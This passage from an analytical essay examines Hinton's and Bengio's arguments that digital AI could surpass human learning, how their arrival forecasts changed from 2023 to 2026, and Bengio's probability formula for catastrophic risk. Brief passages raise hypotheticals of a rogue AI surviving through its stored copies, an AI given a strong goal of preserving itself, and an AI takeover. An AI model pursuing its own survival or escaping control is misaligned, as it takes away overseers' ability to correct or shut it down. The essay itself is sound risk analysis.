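2. Each copy reads a different part of the data and calculates how to change every weight to reduce its own errors.
3. The computers exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them are identical again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. The copy reading about chemistry calculates a change of +0.04, and the copy reading about law calculates −0.02. The average is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. The new value isn't ideal for either text, but after many rounds with billions of weights, the network gets better at predicting both. In a lecture at Queen's University that Stellar Moments summarizes, Hinton asked his audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and keep sharing their weights. After a few years, every student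 would know all thousand courses.

Digital hardware also allows backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to change every weight in a network at once. The calculation works backward from the error at the output and requires knowing exactly how each unit transforms its inputs. Nobody knows this for an analog device whose parts vary in ways that haven't been measured. Hinton said in the Cambridge abstract that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

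"Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said that May, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. This is true of copies in training. The copies of a finished chatbot that customers use normally have fixed weights, so one copy learns nothing from another's conversations until the company trains the model again.

### Thirteen thousand years of talking

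Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts a number on the difference between computers and people. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computers can exchange trillions of weights. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up 16 bits, a common precision, then sending them all at the speed of speech would take:

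10<sup>12</sup> weights × 16 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds ≈ 13,000 years

A network link of the kind AI data centers use carries 400 gigabits per second, about ten billion times as fast as speech. It would transfer 16 trillion bits in 40 seconds. Hinton's estimates of the advantage vary. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025, digital systems share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people, while in the summary of the Queen's lecture the figure is billions.

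These figures exaggerate how much more *knowledge* computers exchange, because most of the bits in a set of weight changes are redundant. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that they could compress the changes by a factor of several hundred without making the trained network less accurate. Speakers choose what to say to suit what the listener already knows, so a sentence as short as "The bridge is out" may change a driver's whole route. Computers' advantage is probably still enormous, but nobody can calculate it from bandwidth alone. A faster connection between two brains wouldn't give people the same ability, because neither brain could use the other's synapse strengths.

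### A trillion connections against a hundred trillion

Hinton was also impressed by how much LLMs knew for their size. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knew far more than any person. He inferred that it had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Fortune (2023) reports a similar comparison, in which he said the technology behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections and suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than people.

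Estimates of how much more a chatbot knows than a person are very rough. In the interview Fortune covered, Hinton said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew hundreds of times more than any one person. According to Brown, he said a thousand times more, and the abstract of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) gives the figure as thousands of times. Nobody has a standard way to count what a person knows. Much of that knowledge, such as how to cross a crowded room or tell that a friend is upset, is missing from any list of facts. Many of the brain's connections are also for seeing, moving and running the body.

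Hinton later gave an explanation of the difference that is less favorable to LLMs. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he pointed out that a person has 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, which works out to at least 30,000 connections for every second of experience. An LLM has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of experience into relatively few connections, whereas a brain has to learn as much as possible from each experience. If the two are solving different problems, the number of facts per connection doesn't show which of them learns better.

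### What else Bengio counts on each side

Bengio lists further advantages of computers. They have large memories, calculate exactly, and can take in text far faster than a person can by reading or listening. In his Senate testimony, he said that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months what would take "tens of thousands of human lives" to read. That is probably too high. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in seventy years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on roughly eleven trillion words, which is closer to four thousand lifetimes of reading.

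He also points out that programs don't age. A person's expertise takes decades to build and disappears at death, but a company can store a model's weights and run the model again on new machines. This also makes a rogue AI harder to get rid of, since destroying one computer leaves the copies on other computers intact.

Bengio counts inductive biases in the brain's favor. Evolution could not have passed on much detailed knowledge along with them. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, while a trillion weights at 16 bits take up two million megabytes. A baby must therefore inherit mostly rules for growing a brain and learning with it. Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, which summarizes an interview with a neuroscientist, suggests that the genome provides these rules by encoding efficient architectures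 and reward functions, the signals that guide what a learner pursues.

### Learning more from less

A child learns to speak fluently after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while Llama 3 was trained on about a hundred thousand times as much text. This gap is the main objection to Hinton's claim that digital systems learn better than brains.

Hinton replied at the MIT panel that people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and a blank neural network can learn from a little data, which is unfair because the undergraduate already knows a great deal. An LLM also starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge and can often learn the task from a few examples in its instructions, so the gap between the undergraduate and an LLM is much smaller. But his reply does not explain how the undergraduate came to know so much after so little reading, and the genome is too small to have supplied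 that knowledge.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models generalize much worse than people. He argued that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but not why they learn mathematics and programming from few examples, since their ancestors did neither. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

Experiments suggest that engineers can bring the amount of data a machine needs to learn language closer to what a child needs, at least for the basics. Alex Warstadt and colleagues run the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. On the organizers' tests, which largely covered grammar and understanding short texts, the best entries in 2023 outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to do better,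 so more computation can partly make up for a shortage of text. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, none of these systems came close to the general understanding of a ten-year-old.

Data efficiency matters less in fields with plentiful data, such as programming, than in a new science or a struggle with people who keep changing their tactics. In those cases, a system that learns little from each example can't make up for it by reading more.

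### From reaching the human level to passing it

Pooling weight changes makes training faster but doesn't improve the resulting model. If a thousand copies each read one piece of text, the average of their changes is exactly the change that one computer would have made after reading all thousand pieces. A training run that takes three months on 10,000 chips would take a single chip 2,500 years. But if the training method produces a model that reasons badly, adding copies will only produce that model sooner.

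Broad experience can improve judgment as well as add facts. In Hinton's example, a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, gave a contrasting example at the MIT panel. His students had built systems that could recognize about 100,000 species, more than any naturalist could, but no machine then came close to "a lousy biologist" in planning an experiment. AI has since become much better at that sort of work, partly because companies started training models to reason through problems in words, a separate advance that Hinton's comparison gave no reason to expect.

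Copies also share mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but the majority of 101 copies with the same accuracy and identical errors will be right only 60% of the time. Varying the copies' instructions helps somewhat. Hinton cites a Microsoft system that diagnoses better than most doctors, in which copies of one model play different roles and discuss the patient. But copies can't correct a false claim they all learned in training unless they can test it.

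Hinton conceded a related point in the February 2026 interview: a network that learns Go by imitating experts will never get much better than the experts, and LLMs begin by imitating human writers. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo became far better than people when it began to play against itself, which gave it an endless supply of new games. Hinton suggests that a language model could do something similar by reasoning from its beliefs, finding contradictions and correcting them. This would probably help, but a set of beliefs can be consistent and still false, while the rules of Go settle who won. AI has passed people most clearly where something outside the model can check its answers, as in games and, more recently, mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof.

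Bengio goes too far in his essay on the psychology of AI researchers when he says that once AI has the principles of human-level intelligence, "we will automatically get superhuman AI systems". In his testimony he said only that this was likely. How likely it is depends on what has reached the human level. The digital-advantage premise is about a computer with human-level *learning abilities*. If a machine learned as much from each page as a person does, and could also read four thousand lifetimes' worth of pages, it would very probably surpass people in most fields. The brain's efficiency supports this version of the premise because it shows that there is a better way of learning that engineers could find.

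A machine with human-level *performance* is a different case. If an AI matches a good lawyer only because it has read four thousand lifetimes of text, its performance already reflects its advantage in reading, and Bengio can't count that advantage again as a reason to expect further improvement. To improve, it would need more data, a better training method or some way to check its own work, and people will have to try these to find out whether any is enough.

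An AI only as skilled as a competent professional would still outdo people in speed and numbers. A company could run a million copies of it day and night. This falls short of the superintelligence in Bengio's Claim 1, but a million copies with ordinary hacking skill might still be dangerous.

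## How Bengio and Hinton changed their dates in 2023, and since

In the first half of 2023, Bengio and Hinton both concluded that AI could match or surpass people within about twenty years. Until then they had expected this to take several decades or longer. They gave their new dates in blog posts, interviews, a Senate hearing and a tweet. Some of the dates are for human-level AI, some are for superhuman AI, and others are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can learn any intellectual task a person can. The calendar years in the table are counted from the date of each statement.

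| Date | Who | What would arrive | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hinton | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028–2043 |
| June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence | 2028–2043 |
| July 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | By about 2043 |
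| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | 2028–2043 |
| Early 2024 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 50% chance within 20 years | By 2044 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | AGI | 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029–2044 |
| August 2025 | Hinton | AGI | 5 to 20 years | 2030–2045 |
| January 2026 | Bengio | AI that can do most human tasks | Within 5 years if progress is fast, longer if it hits limits | By 2031, or later |
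| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

### Bengio's dates

In 2012 Bengio said a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). Around 2019 he still thought human-level AI was so distant that it would probably work quite differently from existing systems. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI, and followed its argument, but he expected the danger to matter only in the distant future.

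In 2023 Bengio described his earlier estimate in several ways. He put it at 20 to 100 years in his June FAQ and, similarly, at between a few decades and a century in the main text of his July testimony. But he wrote "decades or even centuries" in the summary of that testimony, and "decades to centuries" in his August essay on the psychology of AI researchers. "Centuries" implies an upper end of at least 200 years. He was recalling the estimate after he had changed his mind, and he may never have had an exact number. The discrepancy affects how dramatic his change of mind looks, but not his new estimate.

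Bengio's new estimate also has discrepancies. In June, he estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between mid-2028 and mid-2043. In August, he gave the same range for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. He didn't mention the change in target or confidence, and new evidence probably didn't prompt either one. His definitions of human-level and superhuman AI nearly overlap, and he expected superhuman AI to follow human-level AI almost automatically.

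Bengio's statements about the first five years are harder to reconcile. If the 5% outside his June interval is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave superhuman AI only a 2.5% chance of arriving before mid-2028. Yet in July he told senators that human-level AI might arrive within the next few years, and that the possibility of its arriving within five was particularly worrying. Few listeners would take "possibly within the next few years" to mean one chance in forty, though it can be reasonable to worry about a chance that small if the result could be a catastrophe, as Bengio argues. He described no calculation behind the interval, so it is probably best read as a rough statement of what he expected.

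Bengio's later statements are vaguer. In April 2024, University Affairs reported that he thought superhuman AI could arrive in the next two decades "or even the next few years". At an ALL IN AI industry conference in Montreal, he said of AGI that "it could be a few years, it could be decades", according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. This is much weaker than his June 2023 claim because "decades" has no upper limit.

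Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that Bengio expected major risks from AI within five to ten years. Bengio thinks AI could become dangerous before it matches people at everything, so this forecast does not give a date for human-level AI. Fortune has also published the article with a date of May 2026, so a reader could easily mistake the old forecast for a new one.

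Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Bengio said in January 2026 that AI might be able to perform most human tasks within five years, or that progress might be slower if the technology reached limits nobody had yet seen. The faster case would mean 2031 at the latest, well inside his 2023 range.

A month later he questioned whether such dates mean anything. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he said at the launch of the International AI Safety Report that the idea of AGI reaching human levels was now "meaningless", because there would be systems that were "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and still dangerous in the wrong hands. People who agree on every fact about AI could still give very different dates if they define human-level AI differently. Suppose that AI surpasses people at 60 out of 100 important tasks in 2027 and at the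 last of them in 2045. Human-level AI would arrive in 2027 by his 2023 definition, which requires only "most cognitive tasks", but in 2045 by a definition that requires all of them.

### Hinton's dates

Hinton gave his first new date in an interview with CBS News in March 2023. Futurism quotes him as saying that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might be "20 years or less". He called ChatGPT a kind of idiot savant that doesn't really understand truth, and he did not expect AI to threaten humanity in the next year or two.

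On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. According to The Decoder, he told the paper that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and that he obviously no longer thought so. In March he had put the lower end of his old estimate at 20 years, which was also the upper end of his new one. In May he put it at 30, which made the change look larger.

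Hinton's new estimate also varied from one interview to the next. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and that the models were already very close to human intelligence. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence", and that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. Later that month he told NPR that general intelligence might be "only five years away", according to Musto. Five years is the low end of the range he had posted, so anyone who heard only the NPR interview would have heard a more alarming forecast than the one on Twitter.

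The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, complained at the time that people were discussing how afraid Hinton was and how many experts agreed with him, while ignoring how confident he was. The complaint seems fair, but Hinton later gave some indication of his confidence. In early 2024 he put the probability that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5, as Analytics India Magazine reports. Although he and Bengio are often cited together for the range of "5 to 20 years", Bengio's 95% interval implies a probability of at least 95% that superhuman AI arrives within 20 years.

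Hinton's range hardly changed in 2025, although he said that AI was developing faster than he had expected. In April he told CBS 4 to 19 years. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he also said AGI could arrive in ten years or less, and PPC Land quotes him as saying there was "a good chance" of this. In August he gave a range of "between five and 20 years", which CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) applies to AGI. Analytics India Magazine had used the word "superintelligence" when reporting his change from 30–50 years to 5–20, so a journalist's choice of term may not mean much.

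Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043 in May 2023 and 2030 to 2045 in August 2025. He can't have intended to move his dates later, since he was saying that progress had been surprisingly fast. He was probably repeating familiar round numbers. The statement about ten years or less is a better guide to what he thought in 2025, and it puts a good part of the probability before 2035.

In September 2026 Hinton spoke to US senators at the Capitol. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, dates the briefing to the 16th. Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports him saying that people's estimates for superintelligence had fallen from 30 to 50 years to perhaps 10 or 20, and that many other researchers now expected it in just a few years. He also said that perhaps one year was left to put safeguards in place before people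 lost control completely. That year is a deadline for acting, not a date for superintelligence.

He did the same in November, when he was about to address an informal European meeting on AI in Dublin. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, relays his remarks from the Telegraph. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, perhaps within ten years. Then he heard lectures by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano said it might happen within 18 months, which Hinton found frightening. According to the headline, Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years, but Sanganee quotes no such warning from him.

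The three years come from Christiano, who said that month at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Hinton didn't adopt Christiano's 18 months in any of these remarks. His own "within ten years" means by 2036, about the same date he gave CBS in April 2025, though he has become more alarmed since then.

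Part of the alarm is about AI systems that develop better AI systems. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton thinks such systems are close. In September, Hinton and Bengio had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. If they are right, the pace of past progress, which came from human researchers, is a poor guide to the pace of future progress. A forecaster could reasonably shift much of the probability to earlier dates while keeping the range of possible dates wide.

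### What changed Bengio's mind

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found inputs that made it incoherent and took this as a sign that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually did. He decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", which he and many others had not expected. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he saw clear progress in reasoning as well. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same design principles and just used more computing power and longer training or better data.

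These observations are about both how fast AI was improving and how far it still had to go. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, later measured both with an online Turing test, in which people chatted for five minutes and then judged whether they had been talking to a person. The judges took GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, for a human 20% of the time, GPT-4 about 50% of the time, and real people 66% of the time. By this measure, progress was fast and the remaining gap was fairly small. But ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, scored 22%, slightly better than GPT-3.5, so the test is not a good measure of how close a machine is to human intelligence.

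The evidence about speed was also weaker than it looked, because the release dates made AI seem to be improving about twice as fast as it was. OpenAI released GPT-4 only three and a half months after ChatGPT, but it had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August. Bengio also could not confirm that GPT-4 involved no new principle, because OpenAI kept the model's size, design and training method secret.

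Even an exact measure of how fast AI is improving doesn't give an arrival date unless one also knows how much progress is still needed. Bengio argues in the FAQ that because LLMs became so capable "simply because of scale", minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap in a few years. He grants that it is "very true" that researchers often climb what they take for the last mountain and find another one behind it. But he answers that nobody knows whether there is another mountain, that companies are spending billions of dollars to advance AI, and that prudence is wiser when the stakes are so high. This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't justify being 95% sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2043.

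Bengio's range narrowed from 80 years wide to 15, although a surprise is normally a reason to be less sure of one's forecasts, because it reveals gaps in one's understanding of the subject. Some narrowing makes sense, since people can usually forecast near events to within fewer years than distant ones. The far end of the range is also still about four times the near end, compared with five times before. But he had just found that his old range was badly wrong, and he could have left more room for the new one to be wrong too.

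His remaining reason was his own research on a new way to train large networks, which might supply the missing system 2 abilities. He had spent more than two years on it, and he told the senators that researchers could be close to a breakthrough. He doesn't name the method in his August essay, but it was probably the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which his group introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an answer step by step and learns to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to its score. If one explanation of some data scores three times as high as another, the network should propose it three times as often. Bengio hoped that such a network would consider several explanations instead of only one.

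People who work on a problem every day may know things about it that nobody else does, but others can't check their sense that a breakthrough is near, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own projects. Bengio had been trying to bring system 2 abilities into deep learning for almost a decade by then, which is some evidence that progress on the problem is slow. His research alone had not changed his dates before ChatGPT came out. It mattered afterward because LLMs seemed to have the intuition already, and he thought he knew roughly how to add the reasoning.

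Emotion also played a part, though mainly in what Bengio did about the new dates. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a later talk, he says ChatGPT made him realize that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He already knew some of the arguments about safety, but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not "have a life in 10, 20 years". He says that love, not fear, made him change the direction of his work. The same feelings could also have distorted his forecast, and he admits in the August essay that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. But he also had a strong motive to keep the old dates, because the new ones implied that his life's work might be contributing to a catastrophe.

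### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton had long thought neural networks were inferior to the brain, but he began to doubt this after seeing how much AI had developed in five years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Fortune (2023) reports that he told the Guardian he had realized only "very recently" that the big models were "actually much better than the brain".

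This realization came largely from his comparison of digital computers, which can copy and pool what they learn, with brains and other mortal hardware. The comparison is mainly about how intelligent machines could become, but it also affected his dates. While he believed that AI had to become more like the brain, he had to allow time for people to work out how the brain learns, which they still hadn't done after fifty years of trying. If digital learning was already better, researchers could skip that step and improve the systems they had.

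Hinton's reasoning makes sense, but he was reinterpreting familiar facts and relied on very little new evidence about computers. For at least a decade, engineers at Google, where he worked, and elsewhere had been training copies of a network on different data and combining the results. His argument is a reason to drop the old estimate of 30 to 50 years, but someone who accepted all of it could still choose 10 years or 25.

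His other reason was that a language model could explain jokes, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion weights, and showed it explaining jokes that Google's researchers had written for the purpose. In one joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU chip team, and the whale teaches the team to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of TPU chips.

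A milestone chosen in advance is better evidence than one picked afterward, because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. This one came much earlier than Hinton had expected, so he had good reason to shorten his estimate. But reaching a milestone may not show what the person who chose it expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

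Later tests suggest that AI's ability to explain jokes was real but incomplete. In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues found that people preferred a human's explanation of a New Yorker cartoon caption to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time. Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that ChatGPT explained real jokes well but also invented explanations for sentences that weren't jokes, a mistake that someone who understood jokes wouldn't make. Still, explaining jokes requires knowing about whales, chips and what people find odd, so it is much better evidence of general ability than playing chess was.

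By 2025 Hinton had a further reason, because models had learned to reason in words. In the interview quoted by PPC Land, he explained that an LLM used to produce its answer one word at a time "and that would be it", whereas now it writes words that aren't yet the answer and looks back at them as it works. He said that researchers from "old-fashioned AI" had been "utterly wrong" to claim that neural networks could not reason properly without formal logic. He also described progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as especially fast and frightening.

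### The disagreement over missing ingredients

In 2023, Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked something essential to reasoning, but Hinton disagreed. Bengio nonetheless told senators that all three expected human-level AI to take between a few years and a couple of decades.

Surprisingly, Bengio and Hinton agreed about the date even though they disagreed about the ingredients. Bengio was 95% sure of his range despite thinking that some ingredients were missing, while Hinton had little confidence in his, though he thought they were known. I would have expected Bengio to be the less certain of the two. If nothing is missing, human-level AI requires only more computing power, more data and good engineering, and people can estimate roughly how fast those will grow. But if an idea is missing, the date depends on when somebody has it, which could be next year or in fifty years.

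To be that sure, Bengio needed great faith in research. Suppose he had given a 30% chance that scaling up existing methods would produce superhuman AI by 2043. For the total to reach 95%, researchers would have to find the missing ideas in time in about 93% of the cases where scaling failed:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.93 ≈ 0.95

Even if he had given scaling an 80% chance of being enough, which is high for someone who thought pieces were missing, research would have to succeed in 75% of the remaining cases to reach 95%. He said his concern did not depend on scaling being enough, which is reasonable as a claim about risk. But the 95% interval depends heavily on either scaling or discoveries that nobody had yet made. Apart from the money and effort going into AI, the only reason he gives for expecting such discoveries soon is his own sense that a breakthrough was close.

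A breakthrough in reasoning did come soon, but not from GFlowNets. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in words before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek started with an ordinary LLM, gave it mathematics and programming problems, and rewarded it mainly for right answers. The model's score on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71% during this training.

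Hinton could count this in his favor, because both ingredients were known in 2023. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and in January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues had shown that LLMs solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Bengio could answer that a bigger GPT-4 would not have been enough and that somebody still had to work out how to combine the two. The new models broadly fit the "working hypothesis" for building superhuman AI that he had described in the FAQ, which was to keep the large neural network but train it with system 2 objectives so that it could reason better, be more coherent and imagine plans.

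Bengio and Hinton may have been disagreeing partly about what counts as an ingredient. Hinton was right that the general techniques existed, but there was no working method for turning them into reliable reasoning, as Bengio said. That method appeared a little over a year after the testimony rather than several decades later, which is what matters most for the dates. But Bengio's list also included estimating uncertainty, and in February 2026 Rediff was still reporting that AI was prone to hallucinations, in which a model presents something false as fact.

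## What an earlier date does to the estimate of risk

An arrival date is not an estimate of risk, because superhuman AI might arrive soon and do no harm. In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio proposed a way to get from one to the other. He asked experts for the probabilities of four fairly specific statements instead of a direct guess at the chance of catastrophe:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
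- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will protect people from catastrophe.

All four statements assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way. The result is therefore the risk if nobody takes the danger seriously in time, and not a forecast of what will happen. Bengio combines the four probabilities like this:

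risk ≈ *P<sub>A</sub>* × (1 − (1 − *P<sub>B</sub>*) × (1 − *P<sub>C</sub>*)) × (1 − *P<sub>D</sub>*)

The first factor is the chance that the technology exists and is affordable. In the middle factor, 1 − *P<sub>B</sub>* is the chance that nobody gives the AI a catastrophic goal, and 1 − *P<sub>C</sub>* is the chance that nobody makes a misaligned AI. Their product is the chance of avoiding both, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one happens. The last factor is the chance that the defenses fail.

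The middle factor is exact only if B and C are independent. If each has a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, but it would be only 0.5 if B and C always happened together. They may well tend to happen together, since if anyone can use a superhuman AI, safeguards against both malice and carelessness are likely to be lax.

### From 0.04% to 19%

Bengio reports that the AI researchers he consulted saw a real chance of people finding the missing pieces within a decade, but he gives no figures, so the values in this example are illustrative. His own ranges can supply *P<sub>A</sub>* if we assume how the probability is spread over the years.

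A lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative and is as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice the median. The example treats both Bengio's old range of 20 to 100 years and his new one of 5 to 20 years as 90% intervals, with 5% of the probability below each range and 5% above it.

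The median of the new range is √(5 × 20) = 10 years, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 50%. The median of the old range is √(20 × 100), or about 44.7 years. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.49. The distance of ten years from the old median, in standard deviations, is

(ln 10 − ln 44.7) ÷ 0.49 ≈ −3.06

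Only about 0.1% of a bell curve lies below that point. If *P<sub>B</sub>*, *P<sub>C</sub>* and *P<sub>D</sub>* are all 0.5, the formula gives:

Old range: 0.0011 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%

New range: 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Changing only the date raises the estimate about 450-fold, to 19%. That figure is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. If existing defenses would work nine times out of ten, for example, the estimate falls to about 4%.

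The 450-fold increase is even less reliable, because it depends on the early tail of the old curve, which Bengio never described. If the waiting time itself followed a bell curve with the same two ranges, the chance of arrival within ten years would be 2% on the old range and 29% on the new one. The risk would rise from just under 1% to 11%, about fifteen-fold. A plain bell curve is a poor model, since it gives some probability to arrival before Bengio made his forecast. But nothing known about AI shows that the lognormal's early tail is right either.

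Statement A also has a cost condition, which lowers both figures. Suppose a midsize company could afford a superhuman AI only three years after the first one appeared. The first would then have to arrive within seven years. The new curve gives this a 20% chance, so the 19% figure falls to about 7%. But the formula assigns no risk to a system that only a giant company or a government can afford, even though such a system could also do harm. The sudden algorithmic breakthrough that Bengio fears most could easily produce one.

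The cost condition makes more sense as a question about how many people will have access. Bengio adds that cutting that number by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. That is roughly right for B, if each person with access has a small, independent chance of misusing the AI. It is less convincing for C, because if nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI, the few laboratories that still have access could all make the same mistake.

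### Beyond the ten-year window

The formula covers only the ten years from June 2023. A later arrival date moves much of the risk outside that window without removing it. Keeping the other values at 0.5 and lengthening the window gives these estimates:

| Years from June 2023 | Risk on the old range | Risk on the new range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 36% |
| 50 | 22% | 37.5% |
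| 100 | 36% | 37.5% |

The earlier dates make almost no difference to the estimate of risk over a century. Bengio's new range gives people planning for the next decade good reason to be alarmed, but anyone equally concerned about every generation in the coming century should have been nearly as worried before he revised it.

A ten-year window also moves forward each time the question is asked. The new curve gives superhuman AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by December 2026, so a forecaster who thinks it has not arrived by then has almost no reason to revise the curve. But if the forecaster answers the poll again that month, the ten years run to December 2036, and *P<sub>A</sub>* is then 76% and the risk 28%. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports on an October 2025 interview in which Bengio warned of a threat within the next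 decade. That decade ends in 2035, two years after the one in his poll.

### Time to prepare

A later date would reduce the total risk, not just delay it, if people used the extra time to build better defenses. Bengio told the senators that arrival within five years particularly worried him because scientists, regulators and international organizations would probably need much longer to deal with the threats. He told Global News that society takes time to adapt, whether through legislation, treaties or, "even worse", rethinking its economic and political system.

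This makes D depend on when A comes true. Suppose the defenses would fail 70% of the time if superhuman AI arrived within ten years, 50% if it took ten to twenty, and 20% if it took longer. With B and C as before, the risk over all future years is about 16% on the old curve and 44% on the new one. If the chance of failure were the same whatever the arrival date, the risk would be 37.5% on both curves. So for someone who counts the risk over all future years, the new dates matter mainly because they leave less time to prepare.

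The poll reflects this only if D covers the defenses people have when the AI arrives, because extra years can't improve the defenses they had in 2023.

Bengio recommends calculating the product for each expert's set of answers and then averaging the products, which helps with the dependence between A and D. Suppose one expert expects superhuman AI soon and has little faith in the defenses, with *P<sub>A</sub>* at 0.9 and *P<sub>D</sub>* at 0.1, while another gives the reverse. If both put the middle factor at 0.75, their risks are 61% and just under 1%, and the average is 31%. Averaging their probabilities first and then multiplying would give only 19%, because it ignores that the expert who expects AI sooner also expects weaker defenses.

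Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, warns that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about such conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The two imaginary experts illustrate the problem, since neither believes anything close to 31%. But a government that has to choose its precautions now doesn't know which expert is right, so the average is more useful for making that choice.

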